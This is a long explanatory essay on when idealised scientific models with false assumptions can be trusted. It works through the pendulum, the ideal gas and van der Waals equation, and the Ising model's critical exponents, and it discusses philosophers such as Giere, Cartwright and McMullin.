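# Idealisation in scientific models: when false assumptions can be trusted for prediction

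## What a scientific model is and how it can be false

A scientific model is a simplified object, equation or computer program that scientists study in place of something in the world, which philosophers call the model's target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists the billiard-ball model of a gas, Bohr's model of the atom and the scale model of a bridge as standard examples. Nearly all models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, such as the assumption in physics that a plane has no friction or in economics that people know everything. Some of these models predict very well and others mislead badly, and scientists cannot tell which are which by counting the false assumptions. Philosophers and working scientists have proposed several accounts of how to tell them apart.

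The pendulum is a convenient place to start, because physicists can calculate almost everything about it, including how wrong its model is.

### Theory, law, hypothesis and model

Newtonian mechanics is a theory, a general account of how bodies move under forces, and it covers planets and cannonballs as well as clocks. Physicists test it by applying it again and again, not by any single measurement, and its standing depends on the whole record of results.

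The second law of motion, force equals mass times acceleration, does not by itself predict how a pendulum will move. To apply it to a pendulum, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a physicist has to choose a particular force and make assumptions about how the mass is distributed. Any test of the law is therefore also a test of those choices, and when a prediction fails, physicists usually suspect their list of forces long before the law.

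"This clock's pendulum takes two seconds per full swing" is a hypothesis, a definite claim about one thing that is either true or false. Timing a hundred full swings with a stopwatch will show which. If they take 200.6 seconds, the claim is false if it means exactly two seconds, but true if it means two seconds to the nearest tenth.

The model is a point mass on a massless string in a vacuum, with gravity as the only force besides the pull of the string. No clock contains such a thing. Its attraction is that the second law becomes easy to apply to it. When the string makes an angle θ with the vertical, the part of gravity that pulls the mass m back along its arc is mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a string of length l the second law then gives

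d²θ/dt² = −(g/l) sin θ

and the mass has dropped out. The exact solution needs elliptic functions, which are awkward to handle. For small angles, though, sin θ is very nearly θ itself (in radians), and with that replacement the solution is a plain sine wave whose period is

T = 2π√(l/g).

For one metre of string and g = 9.81 m/s², T is 2.006 seconds.

The modeller's hypothesis connects the model to the real clock, for instance by saying that the clock's period is within one per cent of the model's. She doesn't claim that the clock hangs in a vacuum, so the presence of air refutes her hypothesis only if it changes the period by more than one per cent. A false assumption can therefore refute a hypothesis without refuting the model. But if no useful hypothesis connecting the model to real clocks holds up, physicists stop using the model.

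### Where models stand in relation to theories

Philosophers disagree about whether the ideal pendulum is part of Newtonian mechanics, an illustration of it, or something else. On the older "syntactic" view, a theory is a set of statements in a formal language, and a model is anything that makes those statements true once their terms have been interpreted. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, who held this view, thought models were useful for teaching but otherwise dispensable, because the theory already contains all the information. On the "semantic" view, which Patrick Suppes began, a theory is a family of models. Suppes took these models to be mathematical structures, while Ronald Giere took them to be abstract objects. Ladyman, in *Idealization*, cites Giere's treatment of the simple harmonic oscillator, the idealised system to which the small-angle pendulum belongs. For both Suppes and Giere,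 the ideal pendulum is part of Newtonian mechanics. Frigg, in *Models and Theories* (2023), thinks the choice between the two views is a false one, because theories have both linguistic and non-linguistic parts.

Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison, in a 1999 essay collection they edited, argued that both camps tie models too closely to theories. They described models as mediators, partly independent of both theory and the world. The pendulum gives them some support. Newton's laws don't justify assuming a massless string or determine how small a small angle has to be, so someone who knew about clocks had to decide. But the pendulum model still depends on theory far more than some models do. Ecologists, for example, have a standard predator-prey model that its makers built without any theory of the subject.

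The dispute matters in practice because it affects what people blame when a prediction fails. When a pendulum on a wide swing runs slower than the small-angle formula predicts, people blame the use of that formula, not the law that force equals mass times acceleration. They can do so only if they distinguish the model from the theory.

Nancy Cartwright argued in 1983 that fundamental laws are true only of the objects in models, while laws closer to observation can be true of real things. She has given the simple pendulum as an example of a concrete object that such laws describe. Ladyman replies that the pendulum law holds only for displacements below about ten degrees, so the "simple pendulum" is an abstract picture of some real pendulums some of the time. He seems to be right about this example.

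### How something false can be accurate

On Giere's account, a model that is false of the clock can still be a good model of it if it is like the clock in stated respects and to stated degrees. Saying only that "the model is accurate" is therefore incomplete. The claim has to specify the resp's and degrees of likeness, as in "The model is like this pendulum in its period, to within one per cent, for swings of up to twenty degrees", so that somebody can check it.

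Likeness alone doesn't make one thing a model of another. Two clocks from the same workbench are more like each other than either is like a point mass on a string, yet neither is a model of the other until someone decides to use it as one. Frigg and James Nguyen therefore start from the user. In their account, called DEKI, a user takes the model to stand for the target, picks out certain features of the model, uses a key to convert them into features the target might have, and attributes those to the target. The key can be hard to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through a tank cannot simply multiply the resistance they measure by a hundred, because the relation between the two resistances is nonlinear and complicated, and finding it takes a separate study. For the pendulum's period the key is trivial, since the user reads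 off 2.006 seconds and attributes it to the clock, within a margin. We reach the same verdict on the clock with either account, but only Frigg and Nguyen's has an obvious place for the conversion the ship requires.

Both also allow that a model's success can come from its accurate parts, while its inaccurate parts are harmless. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, objects that many accounts of modelling simply assume this division, and that the assumptions behind it typically do not hold. The pendulum seems to be a case where the division works, because a physicist can calculate separately how much each false assumption contributes to the error. Rice's objection is strongest for models where nobody can calculate this.

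### Leaving out, distorting, approximating

Frigg works through the same model for a child's swing. The teacher who builds the model ignores the blue paint on the seat, which is an abstraction. She assumes that the ropes have no mass and that there is no air resistance, which are two idealisations. She also replaces sin θ with θ, which is an approximation. Philosophers have worked to distinguish these three kinds of simplification.

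Martin Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguish abstraction from idealisation by whether the modeller says something false. Abstracting means leaving a feature out, which makes the description incomplete but still correct, while idealising means describing the target system as having a feature it lacks.

The teacher leaves out both the paint and the friction, and the two omissions seem to be of the same kind. Steffen Ducheyne concluded that idealisation is just a kind of abstraction. Jones distinguishes the two omissions by pointing out that the model does include forces, an argument Frigg develops. The model gives gravity as the total force along the arc, and friction is a force, so leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero, which is false. The model includes no colours at all, so leaving out blue misstates nothing. An omission counts as an abstraction only if the whole category is missing.

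Not everyone uses the words this way. Cartwright, Alan Musgrave and Uskali Mäki all allow that a modeller can say something false merely by neglecting a cause that matters. Musgrave speaks of negligibility assumptions and Mäki of a method of isolation, in which the modeller shuts out all causes but a few. Cartwright uses "abstraction" for the study of a single factor by itself, so asking what air resistance does when nothing else is acting would count as abstraction for her. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but it is also about whether a modeller has to justify what she leaves out. For the clock she plainly does. She needs the claim that the air makes no noticeable difference to the period, which may well be true even though it is false that there is no air.

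There is also disagreement about whether a modeller can idealise without knowing it. Suppose that she never thinks about temperature. A steel wire that warms by ten degrees Celsius lengthens by about 0.012 per cent, which makes the clock lose about five seconds a day. Jones and Frigg hold that whether something is an idealisation depends on what the target is really like, so she has idealised without noticing. Hans Lind holds that it depends on what the scientist believes. In the narrower usage, an idealisation is a deliberate assumption that the modeller knows to be false. This usage has one practical advantage, because she can put a limit on an error she knows about but not on one she has overlooked.

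Approximation is a matter of mathematical closeness. The statement that sin θ is close to θ for small θ is true whether or not anything swings. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, puts the contrast in terms of what a scientist is talking about. An approximation is an inexact description of the target itself. An idealisation brings in a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. His example is a body of unit mass falling through a thin medium with friction coefficient k. Its speed after time t is

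v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

and for small k and early times the first term, gt, is nearly right. Somebody who writes v = gt about the real body has approximated. Somebody who starts to talk about a different body, falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, has idealised. In the same way "roughly two seconds", said of the clock, is an approximation, and the point mass on its massless string is an idealisation.

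Norton insists on this because the second system can have the wrong properties. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but the infinite cylinder it becomes in the limit has a ratio of 2. Similarly, a pendulum in air eventually comes to rest, however thin the air is, but a pendulum in a perfect vacuum on a frictionless pivot never does. The vacuum model gives an excellent prediction of the period in thin air, but it wrongly predicts that the pendulum will swing forever.

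Idealisation has proved hard to define precisely. A false assumption is not always an idealisation. Frigg remarks that setting friction to zero does not idealise a swing so rusty that it hardly moves. Nor does an idealisation have to be approximately true, since some respectable idealisations are far from true. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg found little sign that philosophers were converging on a definition, and he sorted the practice into kinds. In Galilean idealisation, modellers distort the target to make a problem solvable and expect to remove the distortions later. In minimalist idealisation, they include only the few causes that make the difference and don't plan to add the others. In multiple-models idealisation, they build several contradictory models of one target and accept that no single model will suit every purpose. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg add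 in *Idealization* (2014) that each kind has its own justification. The ideal pendulum can be a Galilean idealisation for a clockmaker who plans to add the effects of air later, and a minimalist one for a teacher who wants to show that length and gravity determine the period.

### What the false assumptions cost

The small-angle replacement is the easiest to price. If θ₀ is the widest angle of the swing, in radians, the period of the ideal pendulum without that replacement is

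T = 2π√(l/g) × (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …).

For a one-metre pendulum this gives the following figures. The last column supposes a clock whose gears count every swing as 2.006 seconds.

| Swing to each side | Period | Longer than the formula by | Clock loses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 2.006 s | 0.008% | 7 seconds |
| 10° | 2.010 s | 0.2% | 2.7 minutes |
| 20° | 2.021 s | 0.8% | 11 minutes |
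| 60° | 2.153 s | 7% | 1 hour 38 minutes |

Ladyman puts the limit of the simple law at about ten degrees, while Frigg accepts replacing sin θ with θ up to π/8, or 22.5 degrees. These limits do not really conflict, because the acceptable error depends on the model's use. Frigg's teacher wants to know roughly where a child on a swing will be, so an error of one per cent does not matter to her. A clock with that error would be useless within a day. Norton makes the same point about a ten per cent error, which can be a good result in one setting and a gross failure in another. Philosophers who hold that a model is fit or unfit only for a stated use speak of adequacy for purpose.

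Whether a pendulum model can leave out friction depends more on the question being asked than on the margin of error allowed. Suppose that air drag, in proportion to speed, halves the width of the swing every hundred periods. The period grows by less than one part in a million, or under a tenth of a second a day, so a clockmaker can ignore drag when calculating the period. But after a thousand periods, a little over half an hour, the real pendulum's swing has shrunk to a thousandth of its original width, while the model's hasn't shrunk at all. Anyone working out how strong a spring the clock needs has to include friction.

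Errors can also cancel. Suppose a clock's pendulum is a steel ball ten centimetres across on a steel wire two millimetres thick, with one metre from the pivot to the centre of the ball. Treating the ball as a point makes the calculated period about 0.05 per cent too short, and treating the wire as weightless makes it about 0.05 per cent too long. Either error alone would put the clock out by about 43 seconds a day, but together they nearly cancel. A clockmaker who tested the formula on this pendulum alone would think both assumptions more accurate than they are. If he then replaced the steel ball with an aluminium one of the same size, the wire's share of the weight would roughly triple, and the clock would gain about 80 seconds a day from these two errors alone.

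Jeffry Ramsey, whose argument Frigg reports, held that an approximation's closeness to the right answer is not enough, because it might be a coincidence. The scientist should also be able to control the error, rule out that something else is cancelling it, and give a reason for making the approximation. All of this is possible for the pendulum because a more exact calculation is available for comparison. Philosophers call this sort of check de-idealisation, and they still debate whether idealisations always need it. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* for a looser standard of what counts as de-idealisation.

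### Kinds of prediction

The claims "the model predicts well" and "the model is accurate" are both incomplete, because people use models for different things. The most demanding use is to predict a value, such as 2.006 seconds. A measurement checks that value directly, provided that someone has set the acceptable margin of error beforehand.

Often people only want to predict the direction of a change. If the owner lengthens the pendulum, the clock will run slower. This holds for swings of two degrees or sixty, in air or in a vacuum, and whether the bob is a ball or a point, so the prediction is correct despite every false assumption whose effect was estimated above. It is also a much weaker test of the model than a numerical prediction, since a random guess would be right half the time.

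Some predictions are probabilities. Suppose a workshop cuts its pendulums to one metre with random errors, and two thirds of them come out within a millimetre of that length. The formula then implies that about two thirds of the clocks will keep within 43 seconds a day of the intended rate. One clock that gains or loses a minute a day does not disprove this, because testing it requires a large batch of clocks.

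A projection is conditional on inputs that the model does not supply. If the owner lowers the bob by a centimetre, the period will rise to 2.016 seconds. The model does not predict whether she will lower it, so the projection has not failed if she raises it instead. To check the model fairly, we enter the change she actually made and compare the predicted period with the measured one. People who skip this step blame models for bad guesses about the inputs, or credit them for lucky ones.

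Finally, a prediction can fall inside or outside the conditions in which someone has tested the model. Suppose a clockmaker has timed swings of every width up to twenty degrees and found the formula accurate to one per cent. He can trust it at fifteen degrees. At sixty it is off by seven per cent, and he cannot tell this from the formula because it does not include the angle. If he releases the bob from higher than the pivot, the string goes slack and the bob falls, but the formula still gives 2.006 seconds. Yet on the Moon, much further from anything he has tested, the formula gives 4.94 seconds for small swings and is about right, because it includes gravity, the second law still holds, and the assumption of a vacuum is very nearly true.

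## The ideal gas: false assumptions corrected one at a time

Physicists already have a more exact calculation to compare the pendulum model with, but for gases they had to find one first. In 1662, Robert Boyle published the rule that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. In 1873, the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals produced an equation that corrects for what the rule ignores.

Boyle's rule is now part of the ideal gas law,

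PV = nRT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles and T the absolute temperature. R is 0.08314 litre-bar per mole per kelvin, whatever the gas. Physicists derive the law from a model in which a gas is a swarm of particles flying about at random and bouncing off the walls. Two of the model's assumptions are false of every real gas: that the particles take up no room, and that they do not attract one another.

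### Two constants

Van der Waals corrected each assumption with one constant. If molecules have a size, each keeps the others out of a small region around itself, so they have less space to move in than the vessel's full volume. Let b be the volume that one mole of molecules closes off in this way. For hard spheres it comes to four times the volume of the molecules themselves. Putting V − nb in place of V gives

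P = nRT/(V − nb)

which is higher than the ideal pressure, because molecules with less room hit the walls more often.

Attraction lowers the pressure. Deep inside the gas a molecule has neighbours on every side, and their pulls cancel. A molecule about to hit the wall has neighbours only behind it, and they slow it down. The pull on each such molecule is proportional to the density n/V, and so is the number of molecules arriving at the wall, so the loss of pressure goes as the square of the density. If a is the strength of the attraction, then

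P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

which textbooks usually rearrange as (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

With a and b both set to zero, this is the ideal gas law again. Nobody can do that to carbon dioxide, whose molecules have the size and the attraction they have. But an experimenter can thin the gas out. Multiplying the equation by V/nRT and expanding it for low densities gives

PV/nRT = 1 + (b − a/RT)(n/V) + …

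so the departure from the ideal law shrinks in proportion to the density. Luo and Chua describe the limit as picking out gases at low pressure and high temperature. Heating the gas in a closed vessel does only half the job, since a/RT shrinks and b does not.

### One mole of carbon dioxide

The van der Waals constants for carbon dioxide are usually chosen so that the equation's critical point matches the measured one (304.1 K and 73.8 bar), beyond which liquid and gas are no longer distinct. This gives a = 3.66 litre² bar/mol² and b = 0.0429 litre/mol. At 300 K, RT is 24.94 litre-bar per mole, so the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.94 bar for one mole in one litre. The van der Waals equation gives 24.94/0.9571 − 3.66 = 22.4 bar.

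| One mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K | In 1 litre | In 24 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 24.9 bar | 1.039 bar |
| Volume corrected only | 26.1 bar | 1.041 bar |
| Attraction corrected only | 21.3 bar | 1.033 bar |
| Both corrected (van der Waals) | 22.4 bar | 1.035 bar |
| From measurements | about 22.0 bar | about 1.034 bar |

The last row is calculated from measurements of how far carbon dioxide departs from the ideal law at low density. For one mole in one litre, the ideal law overestimates the pressure by about 13 per cent and the van der Waals equation by about 2 per cent. In 24 litres, roughly the volume of a mole of gas in an ordinary room, the two equations differ by only 0.4 per cent, and most chemists would use the ideal law. The one-litre comparison is a fair test of the van der Waals equation because its constants come from a state about ten times as dense.

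Correcting the volume alone makes the prediction worse, raising it from 13 per cent too high to 18 per cent too high, because the two errors of the ideal law partly cancel, as the errors from the bob and the wire do in the pendulum clock. A physicist who corrected the false assumptions one at a time, starting with this one, and required every correction to improve the prediction would have stopped at the first step.

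Some failures of the ideal gas law are qualitative. At 300 K, carbon dioxide starts to liquefy at about 67 bar, whereas an ideal gas stays a gas at any pressure. The van der Waals equation predicts condensation, though Luo and Chua note that its numerical predictions are often quite inaccurate.

### Cartwright's charge and McMullin's reply

The ideal gas law explains why a car tyre gets harder on a hot day, but no gas obeys it exactly. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Cartwright argued that the same is true of all the great explanatory laws. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies, but if they also carry electric charge, the force is different, so the law is false as a description of what happens. Adding "provided that no other forces act" makes it true, but then it applies to hardly anything. Physicists cannot list all the exceptions either, because on her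 view, as Ladyman reports it, the list is potentially infinite. She therefore thought such laws were true only of the objects in models, which physicists build to explain real ones.

An idealised law can be read as a conditional, such as "if molecules had no size and no attraction, then PV would equal nRT". Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, holds that laws read in this way can be true or close to the truth, and that making them more concrete may bring them closer. This reading allows the law to be true, but it does not yet explain why a truth about an imaginary gas should be useful for a real one, such as carbon dioxide in a cylinder.

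Ernan McMullin, who named Galilean idealisation, tried in 1985 to explain why correcting a model's false assumptions tends to work. He distinguished simplifying the model from simplifying the situation itself, as an experimenter does by polishing a slope to reduce friction. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi 2022) gives the ideal gas law as his example of simplifying the model. McMullin argued, in a passage quoted at length in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism* (Saatsi 2015), that if a model merely fitted the data and captured none of the object's real structure, there would be no reason to expect correcting one of its false assumptions to work. Since such corrections work rather consistently, he concluded that the models must have got something right.

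McMullin's best case is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which an electron orbits a nucleus that never moves, as if the nucleus had infinite mass. On that assumption, the constant that fixes the spectral lines of ionised helium is exactly four times the one for hydrogen. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler measured the ratio as 4.0016. Bohr then gave the two nuclei their real masses, so that each moved slightly as its electron orbited, and calculated a ratio of 4.0016 without adding any adjustable number. It is hard to believe that this would have happened if nothing in the atom resembled a light body bound to a heavy one.

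Yet there are no electron orbits of the kind Bohr described. Luo and Chua, following the historian Helge Kragh, report that persistent disagreements with experiment were a major reason physicists gave up the model, even before Schrödinger's theory replaced it. So a successful correction seems to support the part of the model it corrects, here the two masses and their motion, much more than the rest. For gases, the success of a and b is good evidence that molecules have size and attract one another, but poor evidence that they are hard spheres.

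Saatsi tries to define what it means for a model to "get something right". On his account, a false assumption is harmless if the prediction would still have held with other values in its place. For the mole of carbon dioxide in 24 litres, doubling b would change the pressure by less than 0.2 per cent, so the prediction does not depend on molecules having no size, only on their being small compared with the space they move in. The false assumption entails this weaker claim, which is true. Saatsi does not think accurate prediction alone shows that a model has got something right. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets very well with circles upon circles, but no choice of circles around the Earth would have given a true picture of the solar system.

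Ronald Laymon, another philosopher of science, added the condition that as a real system comes closer to the ideal one, its behaviour must come closer too. Carbon dioxide shows why one correct prediction is not enough. At 300 K and roughly 600 bar it is a liquid slightly denser than water, yet the ideal gas law gives the right pressure, only because two large errors cancel. At 300 bar the agreement disappears. When the gas is at low density, lowering the density further brings the pressure steadily closer to the ideal value, as Laymon's condition requires.

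Whether Laymon's condition holds, however, depends on how the gas is brought closer to the ideal. Molecules that attracted one another but had no size would be more like an ideal gas than real carbon dioxide is. Yet in one litre their pressure would be 21.3 bar, which is further from the ideal 24.9 bar than the 22.4 bar van der Waals's equation gives for carbon dioxide. The condition holds for gases because experimenters can lower the density, which reduces the errors from ignoring size and attraction together.

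### Whether scientists can, or need to, go back

McMullin seems to picture a scientist who starts with the whole complicated situation, simplifies it and can later put back what was removed. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object that scientists seldom work like this, because they often start with something already simple and have no full description to return to. The history of the gas laws supports their objection. Boyle's law came before the van der Waals equation, so Boyle could not have reached it by deleting two terms from that equation. According to Luo and Chua, the discovery of a and b led physicists to see that the ideal law had contained the two assumptions.

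They also doubt that a model's assumptions can be separated so neatly. Their examples are from economics, and one is Frank Knight's 1921 model of economic man, who has perfect knowledge and foresight. Making him more realistic takes more than letting him be uncertain about the future. Knight later saw that a man with perfect foresight needs no intelligence and is in effect a slot machine, so an economist who removes the foresight has to add the power of reasoning, which is a much bigger job. Even small omissions can cause problems, because many factors that are each negligible may matter when added together. Peruzzi and Cevolani (2021), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, reply with a case study of three models from the theory of industrial organisation. They maintain that economists can and do replace idealised assumptions with more realistic ones.

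Van der Waals gave molecular size and attraction separate terms. At low density, more exact theories calculate the whole departure from the ideal law from a single curve showing how the force between two molecules changes with distance, and no point on that curve marks where a molecule's size ends and its attraction begins. Rice's complaint that models do not divide into accurate and inaccurate parts therefore partly applies even to the gas, although the division works well enough to get within 2 per cent.

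Angela Potochnik goes further in a 2017 book, where she describes idealisations as both rampant and unchecked and sees nothing wrong with that. Scientists keep some of them permanently, perhaps to show one important cause as clearly as possible or because no computer could do the full calculation. She adds that scientists put little effort even into controlling the influence of the idealisations they keep. A chemist who uses PV = nRT for a flask of air fits her description, since he will probably never look up a or b. He can safely skip this because other people worked out long ago how large his error could be. Her argument is stronger for models that nobody has ever checked, but it is also less reassuring for those models.

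### Closeness to something more realistic

Luo and Chua accept much of this criticism but think the critics attack too strong a requirement. The critics have shown that scientists cannot compare a model with a complete and true description of the world. But nobody has such a description of anything, so no model would ever be justified if its use depended on one. McMullin himself wrote only of adding the complications back gradually. Luo and Chua therefore require only that a modeller show that the idealised model is close, in the respects that matter for its use, to something she has independent reason to think more realistic. This may also be idealised, as the van der Waals equation is.

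The strictest way to correct a false assumption is to vary a parameter within one family of equations. Van der Waals's equation defines a family with parameters a and b. The ideal gas law is the member where both are zero, and the mathematics shows how fast the others approach it as a and b shrink. Physicists often cannot use this method for other idealisations. Some assumptions do not correspond to any parameter. In other cases the parameter exists, but the results do not change smoothly as it goes to zero. For example, some energies jump as the cosmological constant, which governs the curvature of otherwise empty space, goes to zero. Philosophers have argued that certain idealisations in the theory of magnets and boiling liquids cannot be removed.

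When there is no parameter to vary, modellers can look for the same feature in a different family of models. Luo and Chua's main example is the black hole. The earliest model, published by Karl Schwarzschild in 1916, is an exact solution of Einstein's equations for a perfectly spherical mass. It has a horizon, which nothing inside can escape, and a central singularity, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Real stars rotate and are lumpy, and for a long time many physicists suspected that the singularity was a product of the perfect symmetry. If every piece of a collapsing star falls straight towards one point, they all meet there, but a little sideways motion might make them miss. Nobody could settle this by making the star gradually lumpier on paper, because Einstein's equations are too hard to solve without the symmetry.

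Roger Penrose in 1965, and later Penrose and Stephen Hawking together, avoided solving them. They dropped the symmetry and made more general assumptions, including that energy density is never negative and that spacetime contains a closed trapped surface, which is a surface so deep in a gravitational field that even light sent outwards from it converges. From such assumptions they proved that some possible paths of light or falling matter must end after a finite length and cannot be continued.

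The word "singularity" meant infinite curvature in Schwarzschild's model, but in the theorems it means a path that stops. Luo and Chua acknowledge that neither always implies the other, but they regard the two ideas as continuous because both mark a place where general relativity no longer predicts what happens next. That seems enough to answer the original suspicion, since a breakdown of this sort does not need perfect symmetry, but it does not show that real black holes contain points of infinite curvature. The theorems also introduced a new assumption that needed checking, the trapped surface. In work published in 2009, Demetrios Christodoulou proved that such surfaces can form from quite general starting conditions.

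The other family of models may even come from a different subject. Physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves cleanly only by assuming that spacetime is perfectly flat at infinity. Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli defend this assumption by comparing gravitational waves with radio waves. The energy of radio waves is also clear-cut only far from the transmitter, yet nobody doubts that they can warm an aerial. The strength of this defence depends on how alike the two kinds of wave are, which Luo and Chua admit is open to debate.

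Last, they compare the model's predictions with measurements. One good prediction counts for little, so they check whether predictions get closer to measurements as people refine the model, and whether the remaining gap has a pattern that suggests what to change. A first approximation from Newton's theory of gravity gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit slowly turns, and the gap shook some people's faith in the theory. Alexis Clairaut then carried the same calculation one step further and accounted for the missing half.

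Van der Waals's equation also errs systematically for real carbon dioxide. At low density, it predicts that the effects of molecular size and attraction cancel at the temperature where b equals a/RT, which is about 1,030 K with the constants above. In the real gas they cancel at roughly 715 K, so the effect of attraction must fade faster with heating than van der Waals assumed. In 1949 Otto Redlich and Joseph Kwong made the attraction term weaken as the temperature rises. With constants from the same critical point, their equation gives 22.1 bar for the mole in one litre, and the measured pressure is 22.0 bar.

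Redlich and Kwong justified the change mainly by how well it fitted measurements. McMullin distrusted models whose corrections nobody could derive from theory, even when they predicted well. He criticised quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, because physicists removed infinite quantities from it by a procedure they could not at first justify. Luo and Chua reply that the theory's record had already earned it a good deal of trust before physicists explained in the 1970s why the procedure works. They concede that a stricter reader may not count comparison with measurement as de-idealisation.

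Both sides can agree about carbon dioxide in one litre at 300 K, where measurements exist. They disagree when a chemist needs the pressure of a dense gas at a temperature nobody has tried. She then has only the record of past successes to rely on, and she cannot determine from it how large the error will be.

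## The Ising model: exact predictions from a model wrong in its details

With its usual constants, van der Waals's equation gives the right critical temperature for carbon dioxide, but it is badly wrong about how the density difference between liquid and vapour shrinks to zero as the temperature rises to that point. One degree below, the difference is about half the critical density, but the equation predicts less than a quarter of the critical density. Changing the constants a and b would not help, because that moves the critical point without changing how the difference shrinks. Physicists predict this correctly with a much cruder model, in which the molecules sit on a grid.

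### Arrows on a grid

The German physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed the model in 1920 as a picture of a magnet, and it bears the name of his student Ernst Ising. Every point of a grid carries an arrow that points either up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). The energy of an arrangement of arrows is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − H Σ sᵢ

where the first sum runs over all pairs of neighbours, J is the strength of the coupling between them, and H is the magnetic field from outside. A matching pair contributes −J and a mismatched pair +J, so without a field the energy is lowest when all the arrows point the same way. Heat works against this. At temperature T the probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, and there are far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. When the grid is hot, about half the arrows point each way. When it is cold enough, one direction predominates,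 and the average of s, called the magnetisation m, is no longer zero. Ising showed that a one-dimensional chain of arrows never does this at any temperature above absolute zero, and he wrongly expected the same in three dimensions.

The model also describes a fluid if "up" means that a cell of the grid contains a molecule and "down" means that it is empty. If molecules in neighbouring cells attract each other with energy ε, setting J = ε/4 gives the energy formula above, apart from a constant and a term that acts like a field. A grid with mostly full cells is a liquid, and one with mostly empty cells is a vapour. The difference between their densities, as a fraction of the density of a completely full grid, equals m.

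Almost everything in this picture is false. The magnetic atoms in a crystal obey quantum mechanics, vibrate about their positions and affect more than their nearest neighbours. In many magnets they can point in any direction. The molecules of a fluid do not sit on a grid, and they attract molecules beyond their nearest neighbours. In the model, swapping full and empty cells turns the liquid into the vapour, a symmetry that no real fluid has. The model comes closest to uniaxial magnets, whose crystal structure makes the atoms line up along one axis.

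### The exponent beta

The temperature at which the magnetisation vanishes is the critical temperature, Tc. Just below it, the magnetisation follows a power law,

m ∝ (1 − T/Tc)^β

and β is one of several critical exponents, numbers that describe how quantities behave near the critical point. If somebody brings a magnet a hundred times closer to its critical temperature, the magnetisation falls to 10 per cent of its earlier value when β is 0.5, but only to 22 per cent when β is 0.326.

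Mean-field theory is the easiest way to calculate β. On a cubic grid each arrow has six neighbours, and the theory replaces them with six copies of the average arrow. The magnetisation must then satisfy m = tanh(6Jm/kT), which has a nonzero solution only below Tc = 6J/k. For small m this gives m² ≈ 3(1 − T/Tc), so β is 0.5. Van der Waals's equation also gives 0.5, because its attraction term depends only on the average density. Near the critical point the average is a poor approximation to an arrow's actual neighbours, because large patches of arrows point the same way and an arrow inside an "up" patch has mostly "up" neighbours.

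Nobody has solved the three-dimensional model exactly, but physicists know its exponents very precisely. In *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) used consistency conditions that hold for any system that looks the same at every magnification, as the Ising model does at its critical point. They found ν = 0.62997097 and η = 0.036297612. The exponent ν describes how far one arrow's influence spreads as the temperature nears Tc, and η describes how that influence fades with distance at Tc. The relation β = ν(1 + η)/2 then gives β = 0.32642. Monte Carlo simulations, which sample arrangements of the arrows at random, agree with this value to four decimal places.

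Experimenters have measured β in systems that have little else in common. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* (1999) lists two results for liquid and vapour and one for a mixture of two liquids that separate on one side of a critical temperature. Wertheim and Buchanan measured β in a magnet, iron fluoride, in 1967. Its neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions, but swapping the labels "up" and "down" on every second atom makes its description match the ordinary model.

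| | β |
|---|---|
| Mean-field theory and van der Waals's equation | 0.5 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model | 0.32642 |
| Liquid and vapour, measured | 0.324 ± 0.002 |
| Liquid and vapour, another experiment | 0.341 ± 0.002 |
| Mixture of two liquids, measured | 0.327 ± 0.002 |
| Iron fluoride, measured | 0.325 ± 0.005 |

All four measurements rule out mean-field theory, and three of them agree with the Ising value. The other, 0.341, exceeds the Ising value by seven times its stated uncertainty. This need not count against the model, because the power law is exact only in the limit as the temperature approaches Tc. Further from Tc, the leading correction multiplies it by 1 + A(1 − T/Tc)^0.52, where A differs from one substance to another. If A were 1, fitting a plain power law to data about a tenth of a per cent below Tc would give an exponent of 0.34, even if the Ising value were correct.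 However, explanations of this kind are easy to find after the fact, and only measurements closer to Tc can confirm this one.

### Which details die away

It is not obvious why a model with so many false assumptions should predict β to within one per cent. The American physicist Leo Kadanoff suggested a reason in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson turned his idea into a method of calculation, the renormalisation group, in the early 1970s.

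The procedure divides the grid into cubes of eight neighbouring arrows, two along each side, and replaces each cube with one arrow that points the way most of the eight do, or in a random direction if they tie. The next step is to find the energy formula that gives each pattern of block arrows the same probability as the original arrows give it. The new formula is usually more complicated than the old one, with couplings between diagonal neighbours and terms that involve four arrows at once. The last step halves the spacing between block arrows, so that they are as close together as the original ones were, and the procedure then repeats.

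Above the critical temperature, the couplings get weaker with every round until the arrows are independent of one another. Below it, they get stronger until every arrow points the same way. At the critical temperature, the couplings settle at a set of values, called a fixed point, that further rounds leave unchanged.

Blöte, Luijten and Heringa (1995), in *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions*, used simulations to estimate how fast small departures from these rules grow or shrink. Each doubling of the block size multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by 2^1.587, or about 3.0, and any outside magnetic field by 2^2.4815, or about 5.6. The most persistent of the other details shrinks to 2^−0.82, or about 0.57, of its previous size. After ten doublings, the distance from the critical temperature is 60,000 times as large, while that detail is 0.3 per cent of its original size.

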